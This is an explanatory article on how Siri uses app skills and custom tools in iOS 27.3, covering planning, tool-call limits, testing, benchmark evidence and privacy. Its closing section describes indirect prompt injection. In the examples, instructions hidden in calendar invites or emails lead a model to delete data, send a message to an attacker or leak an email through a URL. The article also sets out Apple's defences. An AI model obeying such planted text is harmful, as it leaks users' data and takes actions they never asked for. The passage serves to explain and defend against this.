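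An agent would also have to find the file. iPhone apps normally cannot read one another's files, so a chatbot app could not read the skills in Elite Hoops. An agent on a Mac could read them from an installed app if the finished app still contains them as readable text. Troughton-Smith is therefore right about the instructions, but the actions need separate work. The idea is most attractive for a company that already has both an app and an MCP server, which could maintain one set of instructions for Siri and the coding agents.

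### The coding-agent skills in Xcode

The skills that come with Xcode 27.3 are for the coding agents that developers use inside it. In June, *Xcode 27 expands agentic coding toolset with Gemini integration* (Mendes, 2026) reported that developers could use Google's Gemini in Xcode, in addition to Claude Code and Codex, to plan, write and review code. *Apple Releases Xcode 27.3 Beta With Three New Features* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that developers can also use GitHub Copilot and test how their apps work with Siri AI.

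If Morgan asked Claude Code to make the intent for editing coaching notes available to Siri, the agent could follow one of Xcode's skills to make the change. It would write Swift code in Elite Hoops, and coaches would never see the skill.

A coding agent and the Siri Integration Advisor can help with the code, so many developers will find it harder to decide which intents to offer and how to describe them.

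Developers could instead use third-party coding-agent skills, including those in public directories, but these may lag behind Apple's changes. For example, the description of *Swift-ios-skills app-intents* covers set phrases, search and schemas but does not mention custom tools for Siri. An agent that relied on it might write an App Shortcut for a request that now needs a tool, so Apple's own skills are the safer choice for the 27.3 betas.

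A coding agent could also draft the app skill. It can read the code and list every action in Elite Hoops, which would help keep the names consistent. But it probably can't learn from the code that coaches say "the passing drill" when they mean last Tuesday's version. Morgan, who knows how coaches talk, would have to add that.

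## What happens when Siri uses a skill?

Siri reads a skill's instructions only when someone makes a request that fits them. Corner Pantry is an invented grocery app that extends the shopping example from Apple's lab. It has five tools: search for a product, add it to the cart, choose a delivery time, choose a payment method and confirm the order. It also has a skill called `grocery-orders`. A customer says, "Order oats, milk and bananas from Corner Pantry for tomorrow morning."

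### How Siri finds and loads the skill

The request goes to the planner, the part of Siri AI that decides which tools and skills to use. In the firmware (the system software) of the first iOS 27.3 beta, Viticci found four new elements in the planner that deal with skills. Apple may change their names before the release, and developers don't need to use them in a skill file.

The first element that matters for the grocery order is `available_skills`, which lists the name and description of each skill Siri can choose from, but not its instructions. Corner Pantry's description might be "Help people fill a cart, arrange delivery, and place or repeat a grocery order", which matches the request well.

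Siri then uses `view_skill` to load the instructions of the skill it has picked. The instructions go into `activated_skill_instructions` and are available for the current turn, which is one message from the user and Siri's response to it. Siri can now read the user's request, the skill and the tool descriptions together.

The fourth element, `get_skill_response`, lets the system receive a skill's result or a follow-up question. A skill is only text and cannot produce a result by itself, so Siri may treat the work it does when following a skill as a separate task, which reports back to the main conversation when it finishes or needs an answer. That would keep long lists of search results out of the conversation, but Viticci's descriptions are too short to confirm this explanation.

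### From the search to the order

Siri first searches for oats. Corner Pantry's code runs the search and returns several products, and Siri has to pick one. The skill could include an instruction for this choice, such as "prefer what the customer bought last time". Siri passes the chosen oats to the tool that adds a product to the cart, then searches for milk.

This customer has bought both whole milk and oat milk recently, so Siri asks which one to order. The answer begins a new turn. Since the planner holds the instructions for the current turn, it may have to supply them again. Otherwise, Siri could stop applying the rule about earlier purchases before it gets to the bananas. Apple presumably handles this, but developers should include a follow-up question when they test a skill.

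Once all three products are in the cart, Siri calls the delivery tool with "tomorrow morning" and the payment tool with the customer's saved card. The customer should see the products, the total and the delivery time before the last tool confirms the order. According to Voorhees, developers will be able to customise how such snippets from their apps look in Siri, starting with iOS 27.3.

The whole order takes nine tool calls: three searches, three additions to the cart, and one call each for delivery, payment and confirmation. If the customer had only said "add bananas to my Corner Pantry cart", Siri would have needed just two calls and could have made them without the skill.

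### Why Siri reads the descriptions first

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Siri's context window has to hold the request, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools return. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word.

Suppose Siri has 40 skills, each with a 30-word description and 500 words of instructions. If Siri read everything, it would read 21,200 words for every request, even one that needed no skill. The descriptions alone total 1,200 words, and adding one skill's instructions brings that to 1,700.

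All 40 skills would take up roughly 28,000 tokens. According to Apple's engineers, the models that apps can run on newer devices have a context window of about 8,000 tokens, up from 4,000. That limit does not apply to Siri's tool requests, which go to Apple's servers, but unneeded text still takes time to process, and some of it may mislead the model. For example, Corner Pantry's rule about preferring earlier purchases makes sense for milk but not for a bookshop, where customers rarely want the novel they bought last month.

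Gubarenko lists several ways the engineers suggested to save space in the on-device models, such as trimming the conversation history, shortening tool outputs and keeping descriptions concise. Shortening tool outputs is useful for Siri too. If Corner Pantry's search returned 50 kinds of oats with full nutritional information, the results could easily be longer than the skill. Five products, each with a name, size and price, would be enough for most customers.

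It is less clear which apps' skills appear in `available_skills`. Siri can use an app's tools only when something connects the app to the conversation, such as the user naming it, and Apple may apply the same rule to skills. If it does, the list will usually be short. Otherwise, Siri may have to pick out a grocery skill from a list that includes skills from every shopping app on the phone.

### What a skill cannot enforce

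When Siri uses a skill, the model reads the instructions as text and then decides what to do next. It also takes into account the customer's words, the earlier conversation and the results of previous calls, any of which may lead it to depart from the instructions. Ordinary app code, by contrast, runs in the order the developer wrote it.

This is why a skill cannot guarantee the order of the steps. Siri can also call a tool directly, without the skill, and developers need to prepare for both.

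A skill can specify the order of steps. For example, Corner Pantry's skill might include an instruction to choose the delivery time before the payment method, because an evening delivery costs more. Calling the payment tool first does little harm if it only selects a card. Confirming the order before choosing a delivery time would be much worse, since the groceries might arrive when nobody is at home.

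Direct calls can cause problems even if the skill is perfect. A customer who filled the cart by hand yesterday might say, "Confirm my Corner Pantry order." Siri can match this directly to the confirmation tool and may never load `grocery-orders`. In that case, if the instruction to check the delivery time appears only in the skill, Siri won't have it.

The developer can deal with both problems in the confirmation tool. Its code should check that the order has an address, a delivery time and a payment method, and stop if any of them is missing. It should also return an error such as "No delivery time chosen", so that Siri can ask the customer for a time, call the delivery tool and try again.

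The engineers advise putting a fixed sequence of steps into one tool. This applies to confirming an order in Corner Pantry, which involves reserving the stock, charging the card and sending the order to the warehouse. If these were three tools and the connection failed after the second, the customer would have paid for an order the warehouse never received. A single tool can either complete the order or return the money.

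Combining the whole order in this way would go too far. A tool that searched, filled the cart and paid in one step would leave no chance to ask about the milk. Customers also change their minds, add things and compare prices, often in an unpredictable order. The searches and the cart are therefore better as separate tools, with the skill guiding Siri between them.

The same caution applies to prohibitions. A skill is a fine place for preferences, such as not suggesting a larger pack unless the customer asks. But if a customer has told Corner Pantry about a nut allergy, the search tool should leave out or clearly mark products with nuts, because an instruction in the skill would help only when Siri loaded the skill and followed it.

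### The limit of 32 tool calls

Siri can make up to 32 tool calls within a skill. This is enough to order oats, milk and bananas, but a family's weekly shop can exceed it. If each product needs one search and one addition to the cart, and the order needs three more calls for delivery, payment and confirmation, then *n* products take 2*n* + 3 calls. The order can therefore include at most 14 products, which take 31 calls, because 15 would take 33.

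In practice, Siri may reach the limit sooner. If a search for "coriander" finds nothing because the shop sells it as "cilantro", Siri has to search again. An order of fourteen products leaves room for only one such retry.

The engineers recommended tools that accept many items at once, which leave much more room. Corner Pantry could change only its cart tool to accept a list of products, or change its search tool as well. The table shows how many calls an order would then take.

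| Products | One product per call | Cart tool accepts a list | Both tools accept lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 14 | 31 | 18 | 5 |
| 15 | 33 | 19 | 5 |
| 28 | 59 | 32 | 5 |
| 29 | 61 | 33 | 5 |

Changing only the cart tool doubles the largest possible order, from 14 products to 28. With both changes, Siri searches once, fills the cart once and makes the three remaining calls, however many products are in the order.

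Tools that accept lists have to handle cases where only some items fail. If the shop has run out of bananas, the cart tool should add the other 14 products and report which one is missing. If it rejected the whole list, Siri would have to work out what had gone wrong and start again. The search tool also has to show which results belong to which product, or Siri might choose almond milk when looking for "almonds".

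In the answers Gubarenko noted, the engineers gave the limit but did not say what Siri does when it reaches it. Siri might stop with an error or ask whether to continue. Developers can reduce the harm by putting steps that are hard to undo last, as Corner Pantry does. A customer whose order stopped at the limit would find a full cart in the app and could pay manually.

### Large collections of items

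When a list is very long, even a single call can be slow unless the tool uses `EntityCollection`. Apple's June developer conference session *Discover new capabilities in the App Intents framework* (2026) introduced this type to improve performance. *WWDC26 Sessions*, a page on Matthew Cassinelli's site that summarizes the session's chapters, explains what makes the call slow.

Normally, the system resolves every entity before it runs an intent. For example, the app loads a photo's details even if the intent only needs to tag it. With `EntityCollection`, the intent gets only the identifiers. In Apple's demonstration, the developer changed one line, the parameter's type, and tagging 1,000 photos became almost instant.

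Siri could tag the photos in one call with either an ordinary list or an `EntityCollection`, but `EntityCollection` prevents that call from taking a long time. The difference would be small for Corner Pantry's 15 products, but it could be large for an app that archives files or a coach's library with several seasons of plays.

It also does not suit every list. The search tool receives words such as "oats" and "milk", which have no identifiers yet, so it needs a list of text. The cart tool could receive identifiers, but these do not include quantities. To handle a request for two cartons of milk, the developer could use a temporary entity that holds a product and a number, similar to the one the engineers suggested for flight searches.

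### Sending sneakers to a partner

Siri can also pass content from one app to another, as in Apple's example of sending favourite sneakers to a partner. The user names the messaging app but not the shopping app. Siri can still find the sneakers if the shopping app has added the user's favourites to the Spotlight index, and it needs no tool from that app because the user isn't buying anything. The messaging app may not need a custom tool either, since Apple's schema for sending a message already has fields for a recipient, attachments and links.

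The request does not need a skill, because it has a few steps in an obvious order and Siri can chain them by itself. A skill in the shopping app could explain what counts as a favourite, but it would help little with the rest, because the app's developer does not know which messaging app the customer will choose.

The two apps also need a form of the content that both can use. Developers could already export an entity as a file or as data, which is enough to send a picture of the sneakers in a message. In iOS 27, Apple added `ValueRepresentation`, which exports an entity as a structured type that the system recognizes. *WWDC26 Sessions* describes a travel app that exports a landmark as a `PlaceDescriptor`, Apple's format for a place. Siri can pass it to Maps to get directions, which Maps couldn't give from a picture of the landmark.

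What Siri can do with an app's content depends partly on what the app exports. *Teaching Siri to talk about your favorite walks in Walk Mate* (Degirmenci, 2026) is a developer's account of preparing a walking app so that Siri could talk about a favourite route, open it by voice and hand it to Maps. The app's entity for a route exports only the coordinates of the starting point. Someone who asks for directions to a favourite walk in Berlin can therefore use Maps to reach the start, but has to return to Walk Mate to follow the route.

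Degirmenci also had to mark the route's name as a property so that Siri could say it. A skill could not make up for such missing data. If Walk Mate had a skill with the instruction "send the full route to Maps", Siri would still have only the starting point to send.

The campus app could export an accessible entrance the same way as the landmark. Maps would then receive the door's position, which matters if the door is on the far side of the building from the steps. The campus app would not need its own directions tool for this request.

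Siri conversations can also continue on another device. A customer might find the sneakers on an iPhone and later tell a Mac, "send those to my sister too." This can fail if the apps on the two devices use different identifiers for the same item. `SyncableEntity`, another addition in iOS 27, lets the developer declare an identifier that is the same on every device, such as a product number from the shop's server. An app that creates its identifiers on each device can pair each one with a shared identifier.

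### Working in the background

Corner Pantry doesn't have to be on screen while Siri fills the cart, because Siri can run the tools in the app's extension. If the app and its extensions share the code for an intent, the system sometimes chooses the wrong one to run it. *WWDC26 Sessions* gives the example of a favourite button in a widget, a small panel on the home screen. The button needs the main app because only the main app can save the change.

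Developers can correct such choices with `ExecutionTargets`. If only the main app can change Corner Pantry's cart, its developer should set the cart tool to run there, even though it may take longer to start. The search tool doesn't change anything, so it could stay in the extension.

An intent normally has 30 seconds to finish, which is enough for a search or an order but not for every task. *App Intents in iOS 27* gives the example of an intent that synchronises a few thousand records, which previously failed if it took longer than that. With `LongRunningIntent`, the developer can ask for more time and report progress, which the system shows in a Live Activity. The developer can also write code that cleans up if the user cancels, for example by deleting a half-finished file.

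A coaching app could use this to turn a season of recorded plays into one video, especially since long-running intents can use the device's graphics processor in the background. While the Live Activity is on screen, Siri can also use the app's tools without the coach naming the app. If one of those tools can stop an export, the coach should be able to say "stop the export" from the lock screen.

Corner Pantry does not need a long-running intent, even though the groceries will not arrive until morning, because its confirmation tool can finish as soon as the shop accepts the order. If the tool waited for the delivery, it would use the phone's resources all night, when the shop could send a notification instead.

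The customer has to wait while the app carries out each action and the model decides on the next, and Apple has not promised a response time. If each call took two seconds, including both waits, the order of three products would take 18 seconds and the order of fourteen just over a minute. The version with lists would take about ten seconds for either order, assuming that longer lists did not slow the tools down much. Developers may therefore have reason to accept lists for the sake of speed, long before their customers reach the limit of 32 calls.

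## How reliably do skills work?

Nobody appears to have published a success rate for app skills in Siri. Apple gave no figures when it announced skills on 3 November 2026 or when its engineers took questions two days later, and the first accounts by developers and reviewers contain none. The evidence is much better for coding agents, which use the same kind of skill file. In controlled tests, skills raised these agents' average success rates by between almost nothing and 17 percentage points, and the agents did worse on some tasks with skills than without them.

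### First impressions of Siri

The few hands-on reports are anecdotes, and they describe Siri AI before it had skills. The developers Tsai had quoted by 11 November discuss how tools and skills are designed, not how often they work. Viticci had read some of Apple's own skills but was still looking forward to testing the new system. Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026) quotes him as saying that during Siri AI's first two months it was "always a bit unclear what would work and what would break" inside apps.

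Cult of Mac's trial of the first beta in June also had mixed results. Siri identified a podcast episode after the writer recalled that its title contained a lot of numbers, which several minutes of Googling had failed to do. It also found the casserole recipe for a group breakfast. The writer's list of misses includes an attempt to repeat an Apple demonstration in which Siri had to identify a location. All of these requests were for information, so a mistake did little harm compared with one in a grocery order.

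Voorhees reports that Apple tells developers schemas give them the best chance of a response. This implies that custom tools are less certain to work, but doesn't show how much less.

### Apple's two layers of tests

Developers can test their apps with two Apple systems. The first, App Intents Testing, checks the app's code. According to Gubarenko, it covers actions, Spotlight indexing, queries (the searches that find an app's entities) and the annotations that connect on-screen content to those entities. For the campus app, one test might look up "Orton Hall" and check that the app returns the right building. Another might report a stuck door and check that the report reaches the maintenance list. These tests are deterministic, meaning the same code and data should give the same result every time.

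Siri Evaluations then tests which tools and skills the model chooses in a given scenario, since that choice can vary. Apple's engineers recommended this order. It saves work because no change to the skill will help if the tool for reporting problems records the wrong door.

An app can pass every test in the first layer and still work badly with Siri. In August, a developer in the EU wrote in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, a thread on Apple's forum, that App Intents Testing and simulator checks could validate parts of an app but did not seem to replace full tests on real devices, including follow-up questions, errors and confirmations. Apple did not let developers in the EU try the new Siri on iPhones. Siri Evaluations covers the model's choices, but developers should still try requests aloud on a phone, at least to check whether Siri hears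 the building names correctly.

### A test case for the campus app

A test case for a skill needs a request, the calls that Siri should make and a definition of failure. The campus app's skill tells Siri to use one tool for reporting faults and another for requesting help, so a request that involves both is a good test. A student might say, "The lift in the science library is broken and I'm stuck on the third floor in my wheelchair."

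Siri should load the `step-free-access` skill, find the science library among the app's buildings, and call the request help tool with the building and the floor. It may also report the broken lift, but the student needs help first. The table shows how the developer might judge several outcomes.

| What Siri does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Loads the skill and requests help on the third floor of the science library | Pass |
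| Does the same, then reports the broken lift | Pass |
| Requests the right help without loading the skill | The student gets help, but the skill's description may need work |
| Reports the lift and does not request help | Fail: nobody comes |
| Requests help at the main library | Fail: the tool is right but the building is wrong |
| Tells the student that help is coming but calls no tool | Fail |

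The developer should also try other wordings, such as "the lift's dead and I can't get down", and requests that should not load the skill, such as "when does the science library close?".

One successful run is weak evidence that a skill works reliably, because the model may handle the same request differently next time. If Siri handled the request correctly 90% of the time, it would still pass three runs in a row 73% of the time. Even after 20 passes out of 20, the failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The engineers gave no schedule for repeating the tests. A new beta is a good reason to run them again, because Apple can change Siri's model while the app stays the same.

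Long requests also give Siri more chances to make a mistake. If it makes each call correctly 98% of the time and errors are independent, it would complete Corner Pantry's nine-call grocery order 83% of the time and the 31-call order 53% of the time. If the search and cart tools accept lists, either order takes five calls and would succeed 90% of the time. Real figures would differ because Siri can recover from some errors, and a long list gives it more to get right in a single call.

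### Checking the calls or grading the answer

Siri Evaluations checks what Siri does. Another common method, called "LLM-as-judge", is to have a second model grade the answer against written criteria. Apple supports this method in a separate framework, for AI features that developers build into their own apps with Apple's Foundation Models.

Ordinary software tests are poorly suited to such features. The programming guide *Evaluations* explains that the same prompt can produce a different sentence on every run, and that a different sentence is not necessarily wrong. A test that checks for one exact sentence would reject nearly every good summary of a coach's notes, while a judge can accept any of them.

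For actions, though, a judge that is given only the answer can miss the most important failure. It might score "Help is on its way" as fully correct when Siri had called no tool. Checking the tool calls catches this, but it would pass a run in which Siri requested help and then advised the student to take the stairs. The two methods work well together, and Apple's separate framework supports both. *Foundation Models Evaluations Reference* lists components for model judges and for checking tool calls and their arguments.

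### The same tasks with and without skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains from skills. It tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance, office work and software engineering. The skills contained general expertise for a type of problem, not the answer to a particular task. The study covered 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools and loads its skills. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, and an automatic check decided whether each attempt succeeded.

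The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Success rates rose most on natural science tasks, by 28.8 points, and least on mathematics and operations research tasks, by 9.7. These figures probably overstate how much a typical skill helps, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

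*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, 2026) tested 98 public software engineering skills on real GitHub projects and found that the average pass rate rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. It found no statistically significant effect for 92 of the skills. With 490 tasks, an average of five per skill, the benchmark could easily miss a modest benefit from any one skill, but not a large benefit from most of them. The few skills that helped raised pass rates by up to 17.7 points and contained steps that the agent would otherwise have left out.

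The agents in Han's tests had less to gain, since they already passed about three-quarters of the checks without skills. Models also learn a lot about programming in training. Even in SkillsBench, software engineering tasks improved by only 11.6 points.

A third comparison, *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), covered 607 tasks from three benchmarks, including SkillsBench, and found a small average gain for every model. The agents received the relevant skills directly, so failure to find them cannot explain why the gain was small. Exact scores are hard to compare between papers because the SkillsBench tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 SkillsBench tasks, but only 79 of them were in the 86-task version that an earlier study used.

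Short skills did better than exhaustive ones in SkillsBench. Skills of compact and standard length raised success rates by 19.0 and 21.5 percentage points, but the most comprehensive raised them by only 0.7. Success rates rose by 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, and by 10.1 on tasks with four or more. The tasks also differed, so the number of skills may not fully explain that gap. Still, Morgan's 130 words for Elite Hoops look like a better model for most apps than a full manual.

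Li and colleagues tested three combinations in which agents wrote their own skills, and success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others followed wrong instructions that were stated with confidence. A developer who asks a coding agent to draft an app skill should therefore have someone who knows the subject check it.

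### When skills make things worse

Thirteen of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench had lower success rates with skills. The largest falls were 7.4 percentage points, on a task about scheduling exams and another about detecting stolen data leaving a network. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so a fall of 7.4 points means only four more failures, and some of the 13 falls may be due to chance. But Li and colleagues examined the runs and found that the skills prescribed one correct but elaborate method, without saying when a simpler one would do, and sometimes replaced a better method that the agent would have used without them.

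*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how skills do harm, using tasks from SkillsBench and Han's benchmark. The researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6's runs on the same task with different skills or with none. They confirmed 125 failures due to a skill. In 38 of these, the agent succeeded without any skill, and in the other 87 with a different one. They also found 182 cases in which the agent completed the task but took much longer or processed far more text than in the comparison run. Because the researchers were looking for harmful cases, these numbers do not show how common such cases are.

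Obviously irrelevant skills rarely caused the failures. In 86 of the 125, a skill that seemed to suit the task led the agent to get a required detail wrong or leave it out. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) mentions a similar problem in Han's benchmark, where some skills conflicted with the project the agent was working on. App skills could cause the same problem. For example, Corner Pantry's rule about choosing what the customer bought last time suits a weekly shop, but not a customer who wants to try something new.

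In most of the slow or costly runs, the skill made the agent do too much. Excessive checking accounted for 67 of the 182. With Siri, extra checks could make a request fail instead of just slowing it down. If Corner Pantry's skill had Siri check each product's stock with a separate call, an order of 14 products would need 45 calls instead of 31, exceeding the limit of 32. The search tool could avoid the extra calls by returning the stock level with each product.

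### Choosing among similar skills

A skill can help only if the agent picks it. Failing to pick a skill was not usually the problem in SkillsBench, but each task there came with skills that people had chosen for it. In everyday use an agent may have many more skills to choose from, and some will sound alike.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested how similar skills affect a model's ability to choose the right one, using pairs such as "Add all numbers together" and "Compute the mean of all values". The model always chose correctly from 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30% when the 20 consisted of similar pairs. Each skill performed a single operation, so the result applies to Siri's tools at least as much as to its skills.

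Numbers matter too. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, gives further figures from what appears to be the same study:

| Skills to choose from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 16–32 | 96–98% |
| 64 | 92% |
| 128 | 78% |
| 256 | 64% |

Siri's limit of 40 tools per app falls in the upper part of this table, so for a developer who uses all 40, similar descriptions are a bigger concern than the total. But the number a model can handle varies widely. In *SkillCoach* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash began to choose skills less well with 26 or 27 unneeded ones in the library, while elsewhere in the same test the decline began only at around 194.

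Agents can also fail by not using a skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) placed the right skill in libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, with the others chosen at random. Most of the decline in performance came between one skill and ten, and the usual mistake was to use none. *Skill++* (2026) attributes 70% of its selection errors to similar, overly general or duplicate skills. The findings are compatible because skills chosen at random are easy to tell apart. Rewriting the descriptions of new skills to distinguish them from older ones nearly eliminated the confusion between similar skills.

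A developer can do the same for skills within one app, such as the campus app's timetable and accessibility skills. But if Siri lists skills from several apps together, the developer of one grocery app cannot rewrite another grocery app's skill description.

### How far the results apply to Siri

The advice about descriptions and length probably carries over to Siri, because Siri also reads short descriptions before loading a skill. How much skills will improve Siri's results is much harder to predict. Of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, 81 would take a human specialist at least an hour. Most tasks people give Siri are far shorter, so it may already succeed at many of them without a skill, which would leave little room for improvement.

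App skills have an advantage over general programming skills because they can contain facts no model could have learned, such as what "favourite" means in a particular shopping app. Li and colleagues advise skill writers to focus on details that an agent cannot infer. However, ready-made scripts were a recurring feature of their most helpful skills, and Siri may not be able to run scripts from a skill.

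A model's success rate with skills can depend on the program that runs it, so testing Siri's underlying model in another program would not be enough. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 61.2% of SkillsBench attempts in Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands. Apple's planner could raise or lower Siri's success rate by a similar amount.

Spoken requests and personal data add difficulties that these benchmarks leave out. The benchmarks use written instructions that are usually complete, but a coach may say "put that on the other one" in a noisy gym, and Siri has to recognise the words before interpreting them. The benchmarks also use fixed files, while every coach's library is different. A skill that passes all its tests with Morgan's sample teams could fail for a club with three teams called the Tigers. Developers should also test with untidy data, including duplicate names and missing notes.

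*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei et al., 2026) argues that results with hand-picked skills are an upper bound on how well skills work in practice, because a deployed agent has to find the right skill among everything installed. The benchmark will compare agents with no skills, with hand-picked skills and with a whole library, and will test the effect of memory from earlier tasks. Its first tasks come from materials science and biology. The team has published the design but no results.

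Developers can get more direct evidence by running the same Siri Evaluations scenarios on their app with and without the skill. If Siri handles 18 of 20 requests correctly with the campus app's tools alone and 19 with the skill, the difference could easily be chance. A rise from 8 to 17 would be a good reason to keep the skill. Some of the 20 requests should be unrelated to accessibility, to check whether the skill makes Siri worse at those.

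## What are the privacy and security risks?

When someone asks Siri to use a custom tool, the device sends part of the request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. The app may then spend money, send a message or delete something.

### What leaves the device

According to Gubarenko's notes, a request that uses a custom tool includes information about the tool and its parameters. For the campus app's help-request tool, this would mean the tool's description, the building and the floor. The model on the servers also needs the result of one call to choose the next, so when Corner Pantry's search returns five kinds of oats, the list presumably goes to Apple's servers too. The skill's instructions presumably do as well.

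In a June interview, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that a user's data "stays on your phone" and that "Apple doesn't get to know any of this stuff" (MacRumors, 2026). The first statement is not quite true of custom tools. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to keep the second promise.

Siri can do some things offline, but requesting help takes a custom tool, which needs an internet connection. A student in a library basement with no internet could not use Siri to request help, so the campus app should also have a button that makes an ordinary phone call.

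### What Apple promises about its servers

In the *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session at Apple's June developer conference, the company's engineers said that Private Cloud Compute servers use the data only to fulfil the request, and that neither Apple nor anyone else can see it. The server deletes the data when it finishes the request, and each restart wipes the storage that could have kept a copy. Apple also designed the system so that it cannot single out a particular person's requests.

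Users don't have to rely entirely on Apple's word for this. Each server must provide an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. If someone installed altered software on a server, the attestation would change and users' devices would reject that server. Anyone can also download a virtual research environment, which runs the same software on a Mac, and look for flaws. Apple may pay people who find them.

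These checks offer more assurance than an ordinary privacy policy, which a company can break without its customers noticing. They show which software is running, but that software could still contain an undiscovered flaw. Apple has therefore removed functions the servers do not need. It also processes images on separate servers, because image files are complex and a malicious one might exploit a flaw in the software that reads it.

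Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* reports that Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud in June, so some of the servers now belong to Google. They use NVIDIA hardware and have the same privacy requirements. Attestation there must rely on at least two independent vendors, so a failure at one should not be enough to pass off altered software as genuine.

### What the app's developer learns

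Apple's promises about its servers do not cover what an app does with the data it receives. Corner Pantry's search tool needs the word "oats", so the shop learns what the customer wants, just as it would if the customer typed it into the app.

The shop may learn only part of what the customer said. If someone asks for oats "because my doctor is worried about my cholesterol", a tool with a single field for the product should receive only "oats". If the tool also has a free-text field for notes, Siri might put the medical reason there.

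Siri can also draw on personal information from elsewhere on the device. If a customer asks to have groceries delivered to a friend, Siri might find the friend's address in a message and pass it to Corner Pantry. The customer may not realise that the shop has the address unless the app shows it before confirming the order.

The developer could then store the data or send it to another company, including one that provides an AI model. Apple's engineers said their guarantees don't cover such outside services. In a privacy label on the App Store, developers have to declare the data their apps collect, even if it goes to someone else's servers. The engineers' simplest advice was not to ask for data the app doesn't need. The campus app's help tool, for instance, could ask whether the student needs step-free assistance without asking why.

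### When Siri gets a request wrong

If a Corner Pantry customer has one order placed on Friday and another due to arrive on Friday, Siri may choose the wrong one when told to "cancel Friday's order". That mistake can leave a family without groceries, which is more serious than the few seconds lost to a mistaken search.

Apple's main safeguard is to ask the user before risky actions. *Secure your app* (2026), an Apple conference session on features that let a model take actions, explains how the system decides when to ask. Each intent, or app action, has internal metadata about the harm it could do. Apple treats deleting things and sending data out as risky, and changing shared content can be too. Before running an intent, the system combines this metadata with the device's current state. If the risk is high, it asks for confirmation, and if the user declines, the intent doesn't run.

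An intent gets its risk metadata from its schema. For example, Apple's schema for deleting photos marks the action as destructive, and a developer who uses the schema doesn't have to do anything more. Over the summer, an Apple engineer cited this protection, among others, when explaining why Siri AI accepted only schema actions.

Custom tools have no schema, and Apple announced them five months after it gave the session. Apple might estimate a tool's risk from its description or ask developers to declare it, but it does not appear to have explained which. Until it does, developers should use App Intents' `requestConfirmation` to add a confirmation to any custom tool that spends money or shares or deletes something. The app's own code triggers the confirmation, so Siri cannot skip it by calling the tool without the skill.

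A confirmation helps only if it lets the user spot a mistake. "Cancel this order?" is too vague, but "Cancel the 15 items arriving on Friday at 9 am?" would alert a customer who meant a different order. If the app asks too often, people start to tap "yes" without reading. Where possible, the developer should also make the action reversible, for example by holding a cancelled order for ten minutes before releasing its delivery slot.

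Asking for confirmation does little to protect the user if someone else is holding the phone. Siri can work from the lock screen, so Apple recommends blocking risky actions until the user unlocks the device. In Apple's sample code, the schema for deleting photos requires an unlocked device by default. For a custom tool, the developer can require one by setting the intent's `authenticationPolicy`.

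In the ride-sharing example, anyone who picked up the phone while a ride's Live Activity was on the lock screen might be able to send the car to a different address unless the tool required authentication.

The table suggests how developers could apply these safeguards to tools from the earlier examples.

| Tool | Possible harm | Ask for confirmation? | Require an unlocked device? |
|---|---|---|---|
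| Search for groceries | Irrelevant results | No | No |
| Add to a coach's notes | A comment on the wrong drill | No, if the coach can undo it | Yes |
| Email plays to another coach | The wrong person gets them | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm a grocery order | Lost money | Yes | Yes |
| Request help on campus | A wasted trip for staff | No | No |

The last row is a matter of judgement. A false alarm wastes someone's time, but a student who has fallen may be unable to unlock the phone or answer a question.

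### When Siri mistakes text for an instruction

When a language model summarises an email, it receives the email and the user's request together as text, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in the email, which Apple calls indirect prompt injection. The attacker only needs a way to get text to Siri, such as a message, a web page or a calendar invitation, and does not need access to the phone.

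Apple's session uses the example of Loose Leaf, an invented social network for tea drinkers. The app's assistant reads the user's calendar to find a good time for a tea party. Anyone can send a calendar invitation, so an event might contain an instruction to delete the user's data.

An injection can change the details of an action or cause a different action. In Apple's examples, a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker instead, and a model asked to summarise an email opens a malicious web page, sending the email's contents in the address.

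Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Apple extends the third to any action with side effects. Siri AI already had all three, since it could read a user's messages and send new ones. Custom tools mainly expand the third, greatly widening the range of actions an attacker might try to trigger, from placing orders to operating physical devices.

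Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a precedent for such leaks. A flaw in Microsoft software could leak data through an image that loaded automatically, without the victim clicking a link or seeing anything on the screen. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

Apple combines two kinds of defence in Siri AI. Confirmations, which are deterministic, work the same way even if an attacker has fooled the model. Spotlighting, which is probabilistic, marks untrusted text so that the model is less likely to obey it, but an attacker may find wording that defeats the marking. Apple recommends deterministic defences as the baseline and acknowledges that solving indirect prompt injection is "an active research area".

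Developers who build their own assistants with Apple's Foundation Models framework can add two kinds of safeguard themselves. `.onToolCall` runs before every tool call and can block it. `.historyTransform` lets the developer mark untrusted text or remove personal details before the model reads the text. With Siri, Apple controls this process, so an app's developer mainly controls what each tool returns and what it checks before acting.

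A tool can expose Siri to text written by strangers, for example if Corner Pantry's search returns customer reviews. Returning only product names, sizes and prices from the shop's own catalogue is much safer.

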